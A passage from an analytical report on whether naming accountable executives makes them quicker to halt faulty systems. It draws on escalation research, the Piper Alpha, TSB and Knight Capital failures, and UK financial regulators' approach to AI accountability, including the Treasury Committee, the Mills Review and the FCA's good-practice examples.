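People who know what their audience wants to hear often move towards its view. An executive who knows that the board wants a product to stay on sale, for example, might lean towards keeping it on sale. Once people have committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments that support what they did, as an executive might on learning that a regulator is investigating a launch they approved six months earlier.

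On this evidence, the UK's duty of responsibility sets a better standard than the US *Park* doctrine, because the reasonable-steps test is a test of process, whereas *Park* comes close to a test of outcome. But managers know that regulators normally examine their steps only after something has gone wrong, so they may feel judged on the outcome under both rules.

### The executive who approved the launch

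In many companies, the natural accountable executive would be whoever approved the AI system's release. That person knows the system and understands the test results, but also has the most to explain if it has to stop. Suppose an executive approves a model in March despite a warning from the safety team, and in May the model starts helping users break into computer networks. Halting it would confirm that the team had been right. The executive could instead order a patch, ask for another week of tests and describe the incidents as rare, each of which might be reasonable on its own.

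Liability could encourage caution in March, when the executive has not yet committed to a view and can still ask for more testing. By May it could give the executive a reason to stop the model, because continuing harm could bring a fine, but also a reason to keep it running, because a halt might become evidence that they should not have approved it.

Simonson and Staw's results suggest two ways to reduce this conflict. The company could decide before release what would make it stop the model, such as a certain number of confirmed break-ins, so that the executive would be following a rule rather than reversing a judgement. It could also give the halt decision to someone who had no part in approving the launch. That person would be in the same position as Staw's students who had inherited the failure, but would probably know less about the system and might take longer to understand the problem.

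### Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

Two recent cybersecurity cases tested the personal liability of technology executives. Both executives were in charge of security, a job that sometimes requires shutting down systems at short notice.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had recently given evidence to it. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a scheme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The company did not disclose the theft until November 2017, after a new chief executive took over, and then dismissed Sullivan.

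In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted a prison sentence, but in May 2023 the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. His lawyers had argued that others at Uber knew about the payment, including its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, whom prosecutors did not charge.

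Tim Brown ran security at SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in a product update that thousands of customers had installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued Brown and the company, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, leaving mainly a claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again.

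The authorities pursued Sullivan for hiding a breach and Brown for what he and SolarWinds said about the company's security. Neither case concerned a delay in shutting down a system. The clearest lesson for other security chiefs was to be careful about what they told regulators and investors, and to share decisions with lawyers and senior colleagues. That probably makes cover-ups less likely, but it could also delay a shutdown, because an executive who wants several colleagues to approve a decision has to wait for them.

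Surveys show that the cases worried people in the profession. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, a cybersecurity company, 70% of security decision-makers said that stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had made them think less of the role. Fastly, a cloud company, reported that 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of concern about this liability, for example by involving security chiefs more in board decisions. Both companies sell security products, and their figures cover opinions and policies, not whether security chiefs now shut down compromised systems sooner.

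### From a banker's fortune to an executive's salary

The banking studies provide the strongest evidence that personal liability changes conduct, but they mostly concern people who owned a large part of the bank they ran. These people also became liable almost automatically when the bank failed. Nobody had to prove they had been careless, and no regulator had to choose their case from among hundreds. A UK senior manager can expect a penalty only if a regulator investigates and proves fault, which has rarely happened.

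A salaried AI executive may also have much more to lose by halting a system than by leaving it running. Suppose an executive earns £1 million a year and holds £20 million of the company's shares. The FCA's highest starting point for a fine, 40% of income, would be £400,000. The executive would lose the same amount immediately, without any investigation, if a halt lowered the share price by 2%. Although owning shares made New England bankers fear their bank's failure, it could make an AI executive fear a halt, particularly if most of the system's harm would fall on people outside the company.

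Deferred pay would put an AI executive closer to the bankers' position. Aldunate and colleagues think their results support proposals to defer part of bankers' pay and reclaim it if things go wrong. For an AI executive, the company would have to tie the deferred pay to harm caused by the system, because tying it to profits or the share price would reward delaying a halt.

The Nevada evidence concerns managers' legal liability, so it is more relevant to salaried executives than the evidence on bank shareholders. But fiduciary duties mainly protect the company and its shareholders. Stronger fiduciary duties might make executives more careful with accounts without giving them much reason to withdraw a profitable system that endangers outsiders.

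In Staw's study of escalation, the students who had made the first decision put more money into it even though they had no shares to lose. A salaried executive who had approved an AI system would probably feel the same pressure to defend that decision, and a heavy penalty for having been wrong could make the mistake harder to admit.

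## What did named people do when an operation had to be stopped?

Official investigators have reconstructed three failures in which people could have stopped an operation but did so late or not at all. These were the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, and the 2018 computer migration at the British bank TSB. In each case, the rules had already made a named person answerable for at least part of what went wrong. Fear of punishment seems to have made little difference. These people mostly lacked reliable information, practice in stopping, or equipment that stopped automatically.

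Investigators examined these cases because they ended badly. An executive who stops a system in time rarely leaves a public record, so the cases can show how halt decisions fail but not how often.

### Piper Alpha and the platforms connected to it

At about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the American oil company Occidental. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. The energy secretary gave Parliament a total of 167 deaths (Hansard, 1990), which includes two men from a rescue boat.

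The Claymore platform, run by Occidental, and the Tartan platform, run by Texaco, sent their oil ashore through a pipeline that Piper Alpha also used. Piper Alpha's emergency valve on this line apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms could flow back into the fire as long as they kept producing. Tartan stopped producing oil at about 10.40 pm and Claymore at about 11 pm.

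The Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971 put one manager in charge of each installation, with general responsibility for the safety of the people on or near it. In an emergency that threatened lives, the manager could take whatever measures were necessary. Neither manager needed a regulator's consent to shut down his platform's production.

Piper Alpha's radio operator broadcast a mayday within minutes, so both men soon knew that the platform was on fire, but they did not know that their own oil could be feeding the flames. On Claymore, the pressure in the oil line stayed steady, which the manager took as a sign that the line was intact. He also expected Piper Alpha's crew to control the fire. Calls to head office were difficult because the platforms' usual link to the shore ran through Piper Alpha.

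The managers had the legal authority to stop production, although popular accounts often say that they lacked permission or that restarting would have cost too much. The companies would have lost some output in a shutdown, and bringing the wells back would have taken time, but nobody's safety depended on keeping the oil flowing. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that both managers were ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform connected to their own. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, his inquiry sat for 180 days, but none of Piper Alpha's senior managers had survived to give evidence.

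The 1971 Act made each manager responsible only for his own platform, and nobody was in charge of all three. Each manager could therefore wait to hear from Piper Alpha or head office. Naming one executive at each of several connected AI companies would likewise leave nobody in charge of all of them.

It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. The gas pipelines between the platforms did more damage than the oil, and the operators could not have released the pressure in them quickly enough to matter. The first pipeline burst about 20 minutes after the first explosion. Stopping the oil would probably have made the fire smaller, but the managers would have had to do it within minutes to have much chance of delaying that rupture.

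On Piper Alpha itself, the diesel fire pumps also needed someone to start them, because the crew kept them on manual while divers were working. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), the inquiry found that this practice was peculiar to Piper Alpha and had continued despite a recommendation to change it. The pumps might not have helped much, because scale had blocked many of the sprinkler heads.

Nobody faced criminal charges over the disaster. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. Later regulations kept the single named manager but changed the conditions in which he or she would have to decide:

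- **Selection and practice.** Lord Cullen recommended that operators consider candidates' ability to command when choosing managers, and that managers and their deputies regularly practise making decisions in emergency exercises.
- **Valves.** Regulations made in 1989 required emergency shutdown valves on the pipelines connected to platforms, so that a crew could cut off the flow close to the platform.
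- **Connected operators.** The Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 require operators of the most hazardous pipelines to prepare and test emergency procedures. Where different companies operate parts of the same pipeline, they have to cooperate.

### TSB's decision to go live

TSB had about 5.2 million customers. It split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computers. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a UK version of Sabadell's own system. Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS would build and run the new system.

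The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the part Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, played in the migration. Abarca was chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in October 2015, and he had started designing the migration before he joined. In February 2016 he co-wrote the memo that recommended it over a separate copy of Lloyds' system. He was the senior manager responsible for TSB's technology, approved under the catch-all function SMF18, and his Statement of Responsibilities included designing and managing the migration.

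Abarca could not approve the migration alone. The board oversaw it and authorised a sub-committee to let a team of executives begin it. But the board relied on him to say whether SABIS was ready, so proceeding would have been hard if he had refused to vouch for SABIS.

Abarca had already played a key part in postponing the migration once. TSB had planned to move its customers on 5 November 2017, but by September it was clear that the bank would not be ready. TSB announced the delay publicly before it had finished working out a new timetable. A named executive was therefore willing to delay a launch when the evidence against it was strong.

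The new plan also fell behind. In January 2018, TSB's risk team warned that moving in April would mean doing more work in parallel and departing from three of the plan's safeguards. Slaughter and May, the law firm the board later hired to investigate, criticised the directors for not asking why TSB expected to be ready only a few months later than first planned when some of the work was much further behind.

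TSB could have waited, because its contract allowed it to use Lloyds' system until 2024. But another postponement would have meant a second public delay and put off the savings that were part of Sabadell's reason for buying the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA to TSB Bank* notes that SABIS had no experience of managing services from UK subcontractors. It also describes the migration as irreversible, which meant that anyone who wanted to stop it had to do so before it happened.

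### The assurances Abarca relied on

SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers, four of which it considered critical. On 4 April 2018, it asked these four to confirm that they were ready. Three replied within a day, and on 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident about the migration, although some tests were unfinished. The fourth replied on 10 April, the same day the board met to decide whether to give Lloyds notice, which would end TSB's right to the separate copy of Lloyds' system.

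These confirmations were weaker than they looked, because to some extent they described what the suppliers expected to achieve, and all except one of them listed tests or other tasks still to be done. SABIS finished its remaining tests on 17 April, and that day Abarca signed a statement to the board that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

The other executives signed the same statement as Abarca, but without his paragraph on SABIS. On 18 April the board considered a 972-page memo that included these statements and recommended going ahead. SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers, so directors who read only their papers would have seen Abarca's assurance but not that the tests behind it were unfinished.

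The migration took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. TSB transferred the data correctly, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve fully.

The PRA penalised Abarca for the checks he did not make before telling the board that SABIS was ready, not for failing to stop the migration. He had not asked SABIS or its suppliers for an updated confirmation in the days before he signed. He also had not established whether SABIS had questioned what the suppliers told it. The Bank of England also faulted him for not making sure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's abilities, even though several services already moved to the new system had run into trouble.

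Abarca might have prevented the failure if he had asked for the test results instead of a letter about them. A major cause was that TSB's two new data centres, which should have been identical, were set up differently in some respects. According to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, Slaughter and May found that SABIS had not tested the system properly before it went live, and TSB accepted that tests across both centres might have revealed the problems. Asking for the results might have shown Abarca that a centre had not been tested, but SABIS might also have given him another confident answer.

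Those involved disagreed about who knew what. Paul Pester, the former chief executive, said that the decision to test only one centre "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board" (Scottish Financial Review, *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report*, 2019). Slaughter and May found that the bank's technology chief had failed to alert management to problems (Williams, *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, 2019). The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless.

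TSB's board rejected parts of the Slaughter and May report. TSB (2019) said the directors had relied on a large amount of evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and early transfers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. But a bank can hold many successful rehearsals without having agreed which results would make it stop. IBM (2018), called in a few days after the migration, had seen no evidence that TSB applied rigorous criteria for going live, though it stressed that its views were preliminary after only three days' work.

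### The fine and the bank's penalty

The PRA fined Abarca in April 2023, almost five years after the migration. It started with 15% of his £777,357 income in the last tax year before the failure, which came to £116,600. He settled early, which reduced the fine by 30% to £81,620, or between five and six weeks' pay.

The PRA had fined the bank £18.9 million in December 2022 and the FCA had fined it another £29.75 million, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's combined £48.65 million. He was fined for breaking a conduct rule, so the case did not test the duty of responsibility.

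Abarca faced the same rules in September 2017, when he helped to postpone the migration, and in April 2018, when he supported it. The penalty therefore cannot explain why he acted differently, although a fine of this size, years later, may seem too small to influence an executive under pressure to finish a large project. The work was obviously unfinished in September, whereas in April he had a letter from a company he used to run, telling him that everything would be ready.

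He had proposed the migration himself, which may also have made it harder for him to stop it. Experiments suggest that people find it hard to abandon a failing course they chose themselves. However, he had been willing to delay the project, and the PRA did not say that loyalty to it had affected his judgement.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because its software kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes.

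Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was due to start that day. The firm's router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market, ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to only seven of them, and nobody checked the eighth. The eighth server still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

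| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician installs the new code in stages and misses one server |
| 8.01 am, 1 August | An internal system starts sending emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| Before 9.30 am | Staff have received 97 of these emails, and nobody acts on them |
| 9.30 am | The market opens, and the eighth server begins sending orders repeatedly |
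| Soon after the open | Senior staff see large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades |
| During the next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the fault while the router stays connected; they remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes the problem worse |
| About 10.15 am | Knight stops the orders |

In those 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of waiting.

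The people watching the positions had good reason to think something was wrong, but not enough information to tell what. The account held trades from several sources, and the screen did not show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm when Knight exceeded it. During heavy trading, the figures were delayed and inaccurate. The 97 emails contained a useful clue, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

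No rule made a particular person at Knight responsible for disconnecting the router. The firm had no procedure for halting it when it behaved strangely, and no instructions for technicians on when to take a faulty system off the market. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

Disconnecting the router would have interrupted customers' trades, but the router handled only about 1% of US share trading, and other brokers could have taken that business for an hour. Knight's technicians instead tried to repair the system while it was running, which might have saved the day's business if they had found the fault quickly. A rule to disconnect the router before diagnosing the fault would have limited the loss even if nobody understood the cause.

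Knight also had a warning the previous October. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not review what would stop its other systems from sending mistaken orders.

### The chief executive's certificate

Nobody was named to stop the router, but the SEC's market access rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the rule. He signed a certification in March 2012, less than five months before the failure.

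Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" in place to comply, when he was required to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC called this a drafting mistake and accepted that he believed he was certifying the right thing. Eight senior employees had signed sub-certifications for him with a similar error, and they too believed that Knight was complying.

The review behind the nine signatures mattered more than the wording, because correct wording would not have disconnected the router. The review had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody had examined what would happen if the router itself went wrong, which was the risk that led to the loss. The chief executive also knew when he signed that staff were still adding systems to the written description of the firm's controls.

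In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The order penalised only the firm, not its chief executive. By then, Knight had lost nearly 40 times that amount in the trading failure and had merged with a competitor. Its owners already had a very strong financial reason to prevent such a failure, so a somewhat larger fine would probably have added little.

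### Kill functions and responsibility for algorithms

EU law now requires trading firms to be able to stop their algorithms quickly. Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required each firm to have "kill functionality", meaning the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or desk produced each order, information that Knight's staff urgently needed. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

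Cancelling unfilled orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the market was filling its orders almost as soon as the router sent them. Other parts of the regulation address this more directly, by requiring firms to have limits that block orders automatically and alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms also need "throttles" that count how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, shut the system off until a designated employee turns it back on. Someone still has to choose a sensible number, but the system can then stop before anyone recognises the emergency.

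Trading venues also have kill functions. An exchange can cancel a firm's orders if a regulator has suspended the firm, or if the firm asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself. These conditions are agreed in advance. When two organisations can both stop orders, they are less likely to defer to each other if the rules specify when each should act.

The EU regulation divides responsibility for algorithms among several people. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithmic system and each substantial update. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be able at any time to reach the people who do. The firm must set clear lines of accountability, but it need not make a single executive personally liable for failing to use the kill function.

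UK rules go further in naming people. The PRA expects the firms it supervises to identify which senior managers are responsible for algorithmic trading. Below them, people who approve trading algorithms or decide whether they still comply with the rules hold a certification function. If the regulators abolish certification as they propose, the annual checks on these people could disappear, although firms would still need a kill function and staff competent to use it.

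### One signature for each batch of medicine

A medicine manufacturer in the EU cannot sell a batch or release it from quarantine until a named person, called the Qualified Person, has certified it. Under Directive 2001/83, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that each batch was made and tested in line with the law and the product's authorisation. The manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available, and each must have a relevant scientific degree and practical experience.

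Suppose a test on a batch of antibiotics gives an odd result on Friday afternoon, and the Qualified Person wants to look at it again on Monday. The batch stays in the warehouse until then. If the same person instead had to interrupt a production line that shipped automatically, the antibiotics would reach pharmacies over the weekend. Waiting would protect patients only in the first case, even though the person, the evidence and the legal penalty could be the same in both.

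The Qualified Person is personally accountable too. National authorities can suspend someone from the role as soon as they open proceedings against them for failing in their duties. This threat is mainly meant to prevent careless signatures. The law does not depend on it to stop a doubtful batch, because a batch can't be released until the Qualified Person signs for it.

Qualified Persons still face commercial pressure, because the manufacturer pays them and loses money while a batch waits. Waiting can also hurt patients if the medicine is scarce. Like Abarca, Qualified Persons have to rely on other people's assurances, particularly when a medicine's ingredients and packaging come from different sites. EU manufacturing guidance allows this if they have continuing evidence that their reliance is justified. Manufacturers rarely publish how many batches their Qualified Persons refuse, so it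 is hard to measure how well the system works.

The Qualified Person's signature allows a batch to be released but gives no control over what happens later. If a fault is found after the batch has reached pharmacies, someone has to order a recall, and each day of delay leaves patients exposed. A manufacturer therefore needs recall procedures as well as a Qualified Person.

### Information, authority, rehearsal and the default

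| Case | Information | Authority to stop | Rehearsal | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claymore and Tartan | A visible fire, but no sign that their oil was feeding it | Each manager could stop his own platform | Poor preparation for a fire on a connected platform | Oil kept flowing |
| TSB | Confident letters with unfinished tests behind them | The board, relying on Abarca's statement | Many rehearsals of the migration | The bank stayed on Lloyds' system |
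| Knight Capital | Unread emails and a confusing screen | No clear rule on who should disconnect the router | No incident procedure | The router kept trading |
| Qualified Person | Test results and manufacturing records | One person can withhold a signature | Routine, since every batch needs a decision | The batch stays in quarantine |

At TSB, a safe default was not enough to stop the move. The bank would have stayed where it was if the board had not approved it, so waiting was safe, as it is for a Qualified Person. But the move went ahead because executives had signed assurances, which nobody had tested hard enough. A rule that nothing proceeds without a signature fails if people sign too easily, and they have reasons to do so when a project has a fixed date and an owner waiting for it.

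Good information matters less if a system stops automatically. At Knight, an automatic limit on the firm's total position could have cut off the orders within the first few minutes, before anyone had read the emails or understood the fault. The managers on Claymore and Tartan could have followed a similar rule to stop production if a connected platform sent a mayday, and found out afterwards whether the shutdown was necessary.

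The two platform managers had more authority to halt operations than anyone at TSB or Knight, but one took 40 minutes after the explosion to use it and the other took an hour. They had formal power over their own platforms but little preparation for using it to protect another one. An executive who has the legal right to switch off an AI system but has never practised doing so could hesitate for the same reason.

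Rehearsals have to include the decision to stop. TSB rehearsed the migration repeatedly, but those rehearsals were meant to show that the bank could complete it. In a more useful exercise, the executives would have received an ambiguous test result two days before the deadline and decided whether to cancel. Lord Cullen's recommendation that platform managers practise emergency decisions has the same purpose, and it applies whether or not the person deciding also faces a fine.

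## Who answers for AI in UK financial firms?

Senior managers in UK financial firms each answer for what AI does in their own area, and none answers for AI as such, so several people can be responsible for one faulty model. The regulators chose this arrangement and kept it in 2026, when a committee of MPs asked them to explain how much checking they expect of senior managers. The FCA responded with examples of good and poor practice. These help managers know what to ask, but they don't seem to settle how much testing is enough when a supplier changes a model every week.

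### The decision not to create a head of AI

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked in an October 2022 discussion paper, DP5/22, whether firms should have to give a named senior manager a new prescribed responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought this would not help, according to the regulators' feedback statement a year later, FS2/23. A bank may use AI to detect fraud, approve loans and answer customers' questions, and the people who run those activities already answer for them.

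In April 2024 the regulators published updates on AI that relied on their existing rules. The FCA's update explained how the SMCR and the Consumer Duty apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects most attention to fall on the chief operations officer (SMF24), who normally runs a firm's technology. The chief risk officer (SMF4) normally manages its risk controls. But any senior manager whose area uses AI can be answerable for the results, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that the manager could avoid responsibility by blaming the heads of technology and risk.

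A dedicated head of AI would know the models well, and everyone would know whom to call in an emergency. But that person would answer for lending decisions without running the lending business, and the head of lending might start to treat the model's mistakes as someone else's responsibility. The regulators' choice avoids this problem, but it means several people share responsibility for the same system.

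The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, covers larger banks, those with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA also expects each of these banks to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk, which is the risk of harm from models that are wrong or misused. This manager should make sure that someone independent checks the bank's models, and should act promptly if model risk exceeds what the board has accepted.

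Prompt action could include restricting or withdrawing a model, so SS1/23 comes close to assigning a halt decision. But the person it names is in charge of the bank's overall system for managing models, while the heads of the businesses that use them remain responsible for individual models. SS1/23 covers all kinds of models, although the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

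### A lending model that refuses good applicants

Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on personal loans. After the supplier updates it, the model starts turning down people who would have repaid. At least five senior managers could have to answer for this.

| Senior manager | Responsibility in this case | What he or she would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail lending | Handling applications properly | Fewer approvals |
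| Chief operations officer (SMF24) | Running the system and managing the supplier | A system that works normally |
| Chief risk officer (SMF4) | Risk controls, and often model risk under SS1/23 | Fewer borrowers failing to repay |
| Head of compliance (SMF16) | Checking that the bank follows the FCA's rules | More complaints |
| Chief executive (SMF1) | The whole business | A monthly summary |

The fault would be hard to spot because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 people who apply each month would repay, and the update cuts the bank's approvals among those 6,000 from 5,400 to 4,500. The bank now refuses 900 more good applicants a month. If it also refuses more bad ones, its losses fall and the chief risk officer's figures improve. The head of lending would see fewer approvals, but might conclude that the applicants had become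 weaker.

The managers' responsibilities overlap when the firm has to decide whether to switch the model off. The head of lending could return decisions to staff, the chief operations officer could disconnect the model, and the chief risk officer could demand limits on its use, so each could expect one of the others to act first.

Nobody at the bank may have approved the version that is doing the harm, because the supplier decided to make the update. The head of lending, who approved the original model, might assume that the technology department was checking updates, when that department checked only that the new version ran. The supplier's executives are normally outside the SMCR. A bank could make these responsibilities clear by recording in one Statement of Responsibilities who accepts updates and who suspends the model if an update goes wrong.

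Even a clear record would not prove that anyone was personally liable. A bank may lawfully turn down a good applicant, so a regulator relying on the duty of responsibility would need to find a rule the bank had broken, such as the Consumer Duty or the requirement to have adequate controls.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, despite advice that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. For 95% of customers the outcome is the same as before but faster, while for the other 5% the tool fails badly. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but thinks the point is open to dispute.

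That defence concerns the approval, and it gets weaker once the manager learns about the 5%. The conduct rules and the duty of responsibility also cover what the manager does next. Switching the tool off would return every customer to a month's wait, which is a serious drawback. In the lending example, the head of lending could instead let the model keep approving loans and send every refusal to a human. If the model refuses 40% of applicants, the other 60% would still get a quick answer. This partial halt would be easier to order on incomplete evidence.

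### The Treasury Committee and the regulators

The House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The MPs concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. They recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the major AI and cloud providers brought under the Critical Third Parties regime, which gives the regulators powers over suppliers on which the financial system depends. They also wanted the FCA to publish, by the end of 2026, practical guidance on consumer protection and on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm.

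One reason for the last request was that uncertainty about personal liability may have been discouraging some firms from using AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Clearer guidance could therefore lead to wider and safer use of AI. In TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a trade body submission, some members wanted worked examples of how the SMCR applies when technology comes through a chain of unregulated suppliers. Others wanted guidance only on problems that had been clearly defined and shown to exist.

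The replies appeared on 16 April in the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026). *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's reply, rejected the Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the FCA rejected it too. All three stressed that existing rules already apply to AI. The Treasury also said it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026.

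The regulators were right that the law already covers AI, but the MPs had asked a narrower question about how much assurance a senior manager needs, which a rule requiring "reasonable steps" does not specify. In March, the FCA accepted part of the request by promising to share examples of good and poor practice.

Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, gave a reason for not going further when he said in June that "legislation will never keep up" with AI and that traditional rule-making no longer works in some areas (PYMNTS, *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*, 2026). In October he told the Committee that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI, at least for now.

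### The Mills Review

The FCA's board commissioned Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, sorts uses of AI into five levels of autonomy. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* gives an example of each.

| Human role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Summarises a product's terms |
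| Collaborator | Plans and acts with a person | Compares savings accounts with the user |
| Consultant | Leads, with human guidance | Builds a plan for switching accounts |
| Approver | Prepares steps for a person to sign off | Prepares an application or a transfer |
| Observer | Carries out actions while a person monitors | Makes approved transfers and logs them |

Mills found that the SMCR works well for the first three, and no respondent to the review wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. He did not recommend a new senior management function. But he saw a problem with the last two, because opaque models whose behaviour drifts over time could make it harder to tell which senior manager is really responsible, or to prove that they took reasonable steps. According to Mondaq, the review suggested clearer FCA guidance on those steps and better tools for testing AI before and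 after firms start using it.

The lending model in the example is already at the observer level if it refuses applicants without a human decision. Most firms say they are more cautious with newer systems. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA on 26 October, 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The firms were describing their own practices, and a person who approves hundreds of an agent's suggestions a day may exercise little judgment over them.

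### When the supplier changes the model every week

The FCA published its examples on 19 October. They include 20 short case studies but create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA says it will update them as the technology develops.

Some firms relied on a supplier's assurances without testing them, and others did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. One firm had to redesign a product when its supplier retired the underlying model. According to Mondaq (2026), the FCA suggests that firms negotiate a right to be notified of model updates, and that senior managers take responsibility for AI risks from the design stage. These managers need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI in their areas.

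A head of lending whose supplier updates a model every Monday would learn from this to ask for notice, test the supplier's claims and keep a fallback. She would still not know how thoroughly to test each version, how long she could run it before testing was finished, or what result should make her suspend it. The FCA's publication has a part on senior managers and reasonable steps, but none of the law firms' summaries mentions a standard for frequent updates. National Law Review's list of good practices includes senior managers taking "reasonable steps to understand and mitigate AI risks", but doesn't specify those steps.

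Frequent updates also make the usual way of checking a model too slow. If a full validation takes six weeks, the supplier will have released six newer versions by the time the bank finishes. Mills proposed that firms show good outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of a check at a single point in time. For the lending model, the bank could keep a fixed set of 2,000 past loans that borrowers repaid and run each new version on it before putting it into use. If last week's version refused 200 of those borrowers and the new one refused 320, the bank would keep the old version until someone had explained the difference.

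Because this test uses only people the bank once approved, it would not reveal that a new version had become harsher on people unlike the bank's existing customers. It also works only if the supplier lets the bank keep the old version for a while. Otherwise, the bank can only accept the update or stop using the model, and it may have to choose within a day.

The FCA has a fair argument against a single standard. A weekly test that makes sense for lending would be excessive for a tool that transcribes meetings. But the FCA could require firms to set their own tests and thresholds for suspending a model, in proportion to the harm it could do. This requirement would stay useful as the technology changed, and senior managers would have a definite threshold to act on, which the regulator could check.

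### No route for raising a problem

The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. According to National Law Review, these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, as reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

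None of these accounts gives the number of firms that lacked an escalation route, so it is hard to say how common the problem is, but it matters a great deal for a halt decision. In the lending example, the first person to notice the fault might be a complaints handler who sees several well-paid applicants refused in one week. If the handler does not know whom to tell, the head of lending will not find out, however clearly her Statement of Responsibilities describes her job. She could still be liable for what she should have known, but that would not help the applicants.

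The FCA's examples of good practice include clear triggers for escalation, and compliance, risk and audit staff with the authority to intervene, which would let them act before a senior manager heard about the problem. The FCA also plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. This could help other firms learn from cases where someone stopped a model in time. But if every halt has to be reported to the regulator, a manager who is unsure whether a model is faulty has one more reason to wait, unless the FCA makes clear that it welcomes such reports.

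### Taking a system offline may break a rule too

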